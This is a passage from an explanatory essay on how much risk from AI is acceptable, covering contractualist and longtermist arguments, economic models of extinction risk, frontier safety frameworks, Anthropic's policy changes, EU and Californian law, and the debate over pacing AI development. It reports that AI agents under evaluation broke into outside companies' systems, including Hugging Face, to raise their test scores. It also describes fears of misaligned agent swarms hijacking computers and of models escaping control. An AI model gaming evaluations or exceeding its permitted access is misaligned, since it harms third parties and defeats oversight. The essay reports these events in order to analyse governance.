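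Smith's own proposal is to measure some risks by how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. Suppose someone played Russian roulette on a sleeping person with a revolver picked at random from 200,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which held a single bullet. The risk would be lower than the chatbot's, but a death would need no special explanation, and the player's enjoyment could never justify the act. A fatal toaster fire, by contrast, would need a good deal of explaining. By this test, deploying a chatbot that invents drug doses in normal operation wrongs its users, whereas deploying one that causes deaths only through a chain of unrelated faults may not. The test runs into difficulty at scale, because the most "normal" outcome for the second chatbot is that nobody dies, yet with 100 million users the probability of that is practically zero.

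Consent changes the order again. Surgeons perform operations with a 10% risk of death on patients who understand the odds and would otherwise die. A hospital can ask 1,000 patients for their consent, so the drug pump, which looked worst, may be the easiest of the three to justify. Nobody could get all 100 million electricity customers to agree. Hansson notes that requiring unanimous consent would let any one resident stop everyone else from driving.

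### Prospects beforehand or the victim's complaint

Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. People may object only on their own behalf, which means that many small complaints cannot combine to outweigh a large one. In Scanlon's best-known example, a worker in a television transmitter room is receiving painful electric shocks, and the only way to help is to interrupt a World Cup broadcast. Scanlon concludes that the broadcast should be interrupted, however many people are watching.

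When harm is uncertain, contractualists disagree about which complaint to consider. *Ex ante* contractualists assess each person's prospects before the act and discount a possible harm by its improbability. *Ex post* contractualists start from the outcome and ask what complaint the eventual victim could make. Scanlon first held the ex post view but changed his mind after reading work by Johann Frick, the leading defender of the ex ante view.

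*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) sets out Frick's main argument. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. A safe vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. A risky one would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the safe vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the risky one an expected 9.99. Someone who cared only about one child would therefore choose the risky vaccine, whichever child it was. Afterwards, the health service could tell each family that it did what was best for their child on the evidence it had. The ex post view requires the safe vaccine, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg.

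Suppose the only alternative to each of the three systems is certain to cost one person a finger. Judged by expected value, losing the finger is better in all three cases, because 100 expected deaths are far worse. On the ex ante view, a one-in-ten risk of death is a stronger complaint than a lost finger, so the drug pump is unacceptable. A one-in-a-million risk is a weaker complaint, so the chatbot and the grid controller are acceptable, even though the chatbot will kill about 100 people and save only one finger. On the ex post view, the chatbot and the pump are both unacceptable because each is virtually certain to kill someone.

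The grid controller is a harder case for the ex post view. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, compares two ways of imposing a 1 in 40 million risk of death on each of 40 million Californians. In "Guns", the risks are independent, so there is a 63% chance that at least one person dies. In "Gas", either everyone dies or nobody does. Steuwer argues that an ex post contractualist should discount the complaint of the worst-off person, whoever that turns out to be, by the chance that there will be no victim. The complaint then remains serious in Guns but becomes trivial in Gas, although the expected number of deaths is one in both. By the same reasoning, the grid controller may go ahead to save a finger, but the chatbot may not. People who fear disasters would say the reverse.

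Some contractualists accept that equal expected losses can deserve unequal treatment. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025) compares two acts. One is firing a revolver at a person when one of its six chambers is loaded, and the other is destroying a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. Zameska would destroy the box, because we owe justification to actual people and the box may be empty. This reasoning doesn't help with the grid, because its customers certainly exist. On an ex post view that doesn't discount harms for being improbable, like the one Zameska examines, those customers would have a full complaint, but the toast-maker's neighbour might have one too. Francis rejects the popular versions of both views, and argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to very many people rather than certain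 harm of the same kind to a few.

Each side has a reply to its best-known counterexample. Critics say that the ex post view would forbid aviation and bridge-building, since both are sure to kill somebody. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) discusses Scanlon's early answer, which was that people can reasonably object to carelessness but not to an activity carried out with reasonable precautions. British safety law requires something similar of employers. Critics of the ex ante view say that it could permit a lottery that picks a few people for painful, involuntary medical experiments, if the research were valuable enough to improve everyone's prospects. Frick answers that a policy must be justifiable at every step, including the one where officials seize a particular person whose harm is by then certain.

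Steuwer also revises the ex ante view. If a fact already settles who will die, that person has a full complaint even if nobody can identify them. Suppose the pump always fails for patients with a certain gene variant. A hundred of the patients were then certain to die from the start, and a 90% chance of survival would describe only the hospital's ignorance. Many software errors are like this, because a program fails on particular inputs rather than at random. On Steuwer's view, a developer therefore cannot treat a risk as thinly spread just because nobody has checked who bears it.

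### A share in the benefits

Hansson starts from a person's right not to be exposed to risk, which he thinks others may override if the exposure belongs to "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gains from being allowed to drive. In a complex society, the exchange of risks and benefits has to cover different kinds of each, so someone who never drives may gain from ambulances and deliveries.

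This test depends on facts missing from the three-system table. The chatbot passes if its users gain from the advice and similar people face similar risks. It fails if a company tests it on poor patients and sells the improved version to rich ones. The pump passes if the 1,000 patients have no better treatment, and fails if they bear the risk so that a hospital can cut staff. The grid controller may pass easily, since everyone at risk also uses the electricity.

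Almost any imposition of risk could pass Hansson's test if enough unrelated benefits were counted in its favor. The word "equitable" limits this, because a system that keeps placing its risks on the same people does not become equitable by giving them some small advantage. People can still disagree about what an equitable exchange is. The test also gives little basis for objecting to a disaster that everyone shares equally.

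### Precaution

As Hansson explains, the precautionary principle has a narrower meaning in law than the general instruction to be careful that many people take it to be. Since 1992, the Rio Declaration and European Union law have applied it where there are scientific grounds to suspect a danger to health or the environment but no conclusive proof. In such cases authorities may, and often should, act without waiting for proof. The principle therefore does not apply to the three systems as long as their probabilities are known.

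In practice, some of these probabilities would be better known than others. A hospital would discover a one-in-ten death rate within weeks, and a health service could eventually count the chatbot's victims, but nobody can observe a one-in-a-million chance of total collapse. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that when a calculation gives a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more than its result. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the engineers have made a mistake, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the possibility of a mistake adds about one in a million to the risk and doubles the expected toll to about 200.

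In a 2006 article, Stephen Gardiner proposed restricting the strictest form of the precautionary principle, which tells people to avoid the worst possible outcome. He would apply it only where there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option. This was his answer to the usual objection that precaution forbids everything, since holding a technology back also has dangers. Advanced AI arguably meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third is disputed, because some economists and philosophers think the possible gains are enormous.

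### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. He warns that his risk figures are made up for illustration. In his simpler model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a constant yearly chance of killing everyone, and society decides how many years to run the AI.

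Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

*yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate*,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones puts this value at about 6 for Americans today, from roughly $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 of consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, the value of life would have to rise from 6 to 10 before society should stop. At 2%, the limit is 5, so the average American should not start.

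How soon the value of life reaches 10 depends on the curvature of the utility function, γ (gamma), which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold, at a cumulative extinction risk of 33%. With γ = 2, well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, an average American now has 6 units a year and could never have more than 7. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57%, at a cumulative extinction risk of 4%.

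The same formula gives different answers for different people. With γ = 2 and a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the average American should refuse to run AI, but someone with half the average consumption should want to run it for about five years, at a total risk of about 10%. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so a single limit favours some people over others.

In a second model, the risk occurs once, when society adopts AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking if death rates stay the same and if they halve, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He also considers an extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

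| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or more, infinite wealth hardly raises the limit because well-being is already near its ceiling, but longer life raises it a lot. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change the chance of being alive. With his discount rate, halving mortality turns 50 discounted years of life into about 67, which alone justifies a risk of 25%. The large figures in the γ = 2 and γ = 3 rows therefore come almost entirely from the assumption about lifespan.

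Jones finds the results for γ = 1 unappealing because, when infinite consumption is possible, they imply that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. He also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. This is the same expected-value reasoning applied earlier to the chatbot and the grid controller, and Jones says that people who reject it may want stricter limits.

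### Counting future generations

Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, think extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all future generations from existing. If the grid controller carried a one-in-a-million risk of killing all 8 billion people now living, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives. If a trillion people would otherwise live in the future, counting them would add about a million lives to that loss.

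In Jones's model, if AI does not lengthen lives, the tolerated risk falls towards zero as the discount on the future disappears. If AI does lengthen lives, the tolerated risk rises instead, exceeding 90% even for γ = 3, because future generations, whose welfare is barely discounted, would also live longer. This result assumes that society must adopt AI now or never. If society could wait and get the same long lives later at less risk, a longtermist would have no reason to accept a 90% risk.

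In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for waiting, calculating that lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the future could last a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would use up 1% of it. Longtermism can still accept some extinction risk from AI, because a world without advanced AI faces other dangers, but it allows very little risk that waiting could remove.

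### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) deliberately leaves out future generations and asks what would be best for people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, might cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately rather than never would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

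The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Applying the 3% yearly discount rate from some of Bostrom's later models to this first choice lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%. The limit also differs between people. At the same discount rate, someone who expects 60 more years should accept a risk of up to about 34%, and someone who expects six should accept up to about 84%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose.

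Most of his paper concerns when to launch. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die each year the launch is delayed. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting another year helps existing people only if it cuts that risk by more than about two percentage points. For a longtermist, individual deaths during the delay don't end humanity's future, so the main danger of waiting is extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1% a year, cutting the risk of catastrophe by less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough to justify another year. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who value only their own survival should accept more.

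For many settings, Bostrom recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, while researchers study the actual system. This advice depends on his assumption that safety work advances fastest during the pause, and it requires whoever controls the system to be willing to stop.

### Replies to the calculations

People disagree partly about facts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, launching it now fails even Bostrom's 97% test, and people can reject it without settling how much future generations count.

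Other critics object to the reasoning. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who writes that he is 58 and would like to reach 65, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online complained that its calculations assume away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people would cite them to support acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the existing-people view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

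Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. But patients decide about their own operations, whereas a company that launches superintelligence decides for 8 billion people. Bostrom can reply that those who block it also impose something without consent, since about 170,000 people die every day. Expected-value reasoning gives deaths caused by a launch the same weight as deaths a launch would have prevented. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save will set a much lower limit on acceptable risk, regardless of the lifespan estimates used.

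Later work on Jones's model has moved towards caution. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extended it to allow for safety progress during a pause. In August 2025, a correction to the code showed that for some settings the best policy includes a pause that the original results had missed. Jones turned to prevention in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk* (2025). At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per head in a year. Jones concludes that even people who care only about themselves should want their country to spend more on AI safety.

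## Who sets acceptable risk for AI today

For frontier AI, the company that builds a model usually decides whether its risks are acceptable. European and Californian laws now make large developers explain how they decide, but neither sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Aviation and nuclear regulators, by contrast, publish limits that a design must meet.

### How developers decide that a model is safe enough

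Developers set out their methods in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The frameworks cover large-scale threats to public safety and national security, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They mostly don't cover more ordinary harms, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice.

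A framework starts with a way a model might contribute to a disaster, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The company defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that disaster becomes realistic, and tests new models against it. If a model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards until it considers the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place) low enough for release.

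Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The safeguards include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, bounties for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic recommends that every developer at this threshold make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Experiments can estimate how much a model helps but not how much help is significant, so whoever interprets that word decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff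 member who oversees the policy, make the final decision.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold also takes judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, which was a threshold in its policy at the time. But Anthropic (2026) added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming hard and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

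### Limits on capability and limits on risk

People care about dangerous capabilities mainly because of the harm they might lead to, so Koessler and colleagues consider stating the limit in terms of harm. For example, a company might decide that its system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

They consider such risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. A company that sets a risk threshold states explicitly how much risk it will accept, so outsiders can compare that with the risks society accepts elsewhere. The same standard applies to a powerful model with strong safeguards and a weaker model with none. A company that has committed to a figure in advance will also find it harder to rationalize releasing a profitable but dangerous model.

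The main drawback is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Suppose a company will tolerate a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that its model helps someone carry out a mass killing, and its experts estimate that without safeguards the chance is 1 in 1,000. The safeguards have to stop 90% of such attacks. If the true chance is 1 in 100, they have to stop 99%. There is no long record of past attacks to show which estimate is right, and a company with a model to sell has a reason to prefer the lower one. Even with perfect estimates, the company would have to decide how many deaths are as bad as a billion dollars of damage, and whether a model's benefits justify a higher limit.

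Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is too much.

Other experts broadly agree that companies should not decide alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts, 268 of them from a network that advises the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The 166 who took part in autumn 2024 said how far they agreed with up to 98 statements. A public consultation at about the same time let other people raise points that the survey had missed.

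Participants generally wanted several kinds of stakeholder to set thresholds, and opposed leaving the task to companies or governments alone. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds and governments to enforce them. Most thought a company should announce publicly when a model exceeds a threshold, but they disagreed on what else it should do. They saw conflicts of interest as a particular problem, since a company can stay below a threshold by underestimating a risk, deliberately or not.

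The experts reached no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold. The statements put to them included basing thresholds on cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, the limits used in other industries or people's preferences, which are much the same methods that engineers and economists have argued over since the 1960s. The experts also disagreed about limits on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Few wanted to judge a model by compute alone because, although it is easy to measure, it is a poor proxy for risk.

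In their survey, Schuett and colleagues never directly asked whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable. Some participants raised doubts anyway. The results are therefore better evidence of how experts would like society to set limits than of whether they would accept a given limit.

### How Anthropic changed its promise

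In its first policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. The policy defined a series of capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception considerably by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be binding.

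Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties each act sensibly but together produce a result that nobody wants. It argued that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful company stops to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report a second reason for the change. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

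The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its existing protections, but treats some stronger ones, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, as recommendations for everyone. It will delay a highly capable model to meet the industry-wide standard if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

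Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the overall risk from its models and why it believes the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, its headings describe unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers may well disagree about what probability of disaster these phrases allow.

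Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy because a company that pauses gives up money, which makes its warning credible and might push governments to act. A report of unacceptably high risk will have less effect if the company does not pause. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitment without the extra transparency and that Anthropic will in effect judge its own work, and they think a company that believes in the collective action problem ought to campaign harder for regulation. But they came to see the change as better on balance, because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep.

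Anthropic's reasoning is sound if a pause would not affect its competitors. But any developer that considers itself more responsible than the rest can reason the same way, and if they all do, none will pause, even if each would prefer that they all did. The policy has changed several times since. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may still choose to pause, and version 3.2 allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, to ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports. The latest version that Anthropic (2026) lists is 3.4, from July 2026.

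### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Companies can judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by rivals' models. This is often reasonable, because if anyone can already download a model that gives detailed help with a cyberattack, withholding an equally capable one will prevent few attacks.

Limiting the risk that each new AI model may add doesn't cap total risk if the baseline rises with every release. Suppose each new model may add at most 10% to the risk from the models already available. After 24 releases that each add the full 10%, total risk is almost ten times its starting level, though no developer has broken the rule. If the rule instead limited total risk to 10% above the original level, the second release would break it, because total risk would then be 21% above that level.

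A second problem arises even with only two models. If two companies are each about to release a model that would give terrorists the same dangerous help, each can truthfully argue that its own release adds almost no risk, because the other model will be available anyway. Neither company's calculation shows that the danger would disappear if both held back.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards, on certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time. As one check on this, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk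 from other companies' models. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to warn the public. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. These rules make it harder for total risk to rise unnoticed, but they set no limit on it.

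### What the law requires

Three sets of legal duties bear directly on how much risk from AI is acceptable, and they do not all apply yet.

| Legal duty | Who has to comply | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products, under a postponement that EU legislators agreed in May 2026 |
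| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with the main duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million a year | Since January 2026 |

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, security and the like. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under Measure 4.1 of the code, signatories are expected to set and justify measurable criteria for an acceptable level of each systemic risk (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, 2025). They normally do this by defining tiers of capability, much as they do in their own frameworks.

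Companies also have to leave a safety margin, because a model may turn out more capable than tests suggested and users may find ways around its safeguards. For example, a company that considers it unacceptable for a model to guide novices through 20% of the steps towards a weapon might set its limit at 10%. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must address it before proceeding, for example by restricting the model, adding safeguards or withholding it. The Code thus regulates how companies reason about acceptable risk but lets them set the level, though the European Commission can challenge the result.

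Article 9 covers a different group of systems, those the Act classes as high-risk because of how people use them. It requires providers to reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". It sets no numerical limit and does not say who decides this, so in practice the provider judges first.

In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), the legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino criticised the Commission's draft of this article for requiring providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". Read literally, this would make a company spend any sum on even the smallest reduction in risk, which they considered unworkable. They preferred the European Parliament's version, which required the residual risk to be "reasonably" judged acceptable, because it left room for judgments that depend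 on values and context and for weighing costs against benefits. They also argued that these judgments need legitimacy, and that regulators should give detailed guidance and the people affected should have a say.

The final text addresses part of this criticism. It requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", and applies only to risks they can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. But the test of acceptability itself leaves out Parliament's word "reasonably". A measure can be technically feasible and still cost far more than it is worth, and Article 9 has no equivalent of the British test of gross disproportion. Much will depend on the technical standards that fill in the details.

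California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

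These figures define how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic but don't limit its probability, so a developer still has to decide what probability of an accident with 51 victims is acceptable. Companies use different thresholds for severity. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, while Anthropic refers to "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A chemical attack that killed 200 people, carried out with a model's expert-level help, would count as a catastrophe under Californian law but fall well below OpenAI's threshold.

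SB 53 also fixes part of the baseline problem. It excludes harm from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot already gives the same dangerous answer.

The law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, so companies can benefit from promising little.

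### How the frameworks compare with other industries

Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting what others already do.

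All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues explain that when a company never states its tolerance, its choice of safeguards still implies one, but outsiders cannot examine it or notice if it rises. Many frameworks also said that the company "may consider" steps such as pausing development, without making clear who would make the final decision. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

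The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The 34% does not reflect version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which came out two months later. Scoring also takes judgment, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and an industry a few years old will look weak beside aviation. Still, the industry's youth alone does not easily explain the low scores for risk tolerance. Perhaps no one can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, but a company can state what probability it would refuse to accept.

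### The dispute over who should set the pace

If competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone, someone has to coordinate. Coordination became more urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to improve their test scores. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training and that developers might have to pace progress so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

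The simplest solution would be an agreement between the companies. However, Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might prevent developers from agreeing to a joint pause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development drastically, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of misaligned agents would attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan had three steps:

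- Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries, with government support, agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's advice on when to launch superintelligence depends on a similar factual claim.

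In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects that the industry should not design its own supervision. He grants that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the state requires them and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily, and who earn a fraction of what its staff earn, will either end up applying for jobs there or be outmatched. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen's relationship with the company it audited, Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001.

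Karpf overstates his case when he claims that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, because the September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. His point about pay and independence is stronger. A legal mandate alone would not make evaluators independent, since Enron's audits were compulsory too. Someone other than the company has to choose and pay the evaluators.

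The American government responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

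The government also drew up a framework for vetting frontier models before release, under an order that Trump signed in June. Participation is voluntary, and in August the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). If the framework contains a standard of acceptable risk, the people exposed to that risk cannot find out what it is.

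On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of AI progress and prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the legislation would let the government block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company's defection could endanger the public.

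The proposal largely meets Karpf's demand for state enforcement. His suspicion about who benefits remains, because rules that resemble Anthropic's existing practices would cost Anthropic less than they would cost its competitors. But the proposal would give public officials the authority to decide what "unacceptable" means, which no voluntary framework does.

Anthropic also acted alone. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving future models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. In February the company had argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. Its delays are compatible with that argument if a short delay barely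 reduces a company's lead, but they also show that a leading developer has some room to slow down before its rivals agree to do so.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but it may not become law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

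## Why measures of fairness conflict

A limit on total risk does not settle who should bear it. If a tool wrongly accuses 1,000 people a year of fraud, the errors may be spread across a city or concentrated in its immigrant districts. Researchers detect such patterns with fairness measures, statistical conditions that compare how a system treats different groups. They have proposed dozens, and several of the most appealing usually cannot all be met at once.

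### The main measures

Suppose a tool flags people it predicts will have some outcome, such as committing another crime, or already have one, such as having made a faulty benefit claim. Y is 1 if a person really has the outcome and 0 if not. F is 1 if the tool flags the person and 0 if not. The two groups are a and b. P(F = 1 | Y = 0, a) is the probability that the tool flags a member of group a who does not have the outcome.

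Equal selection rates, also called statistical parity, require the tool to flag the same share of each group:

*P(F = 1 | a) = P(F = 1 | b)*

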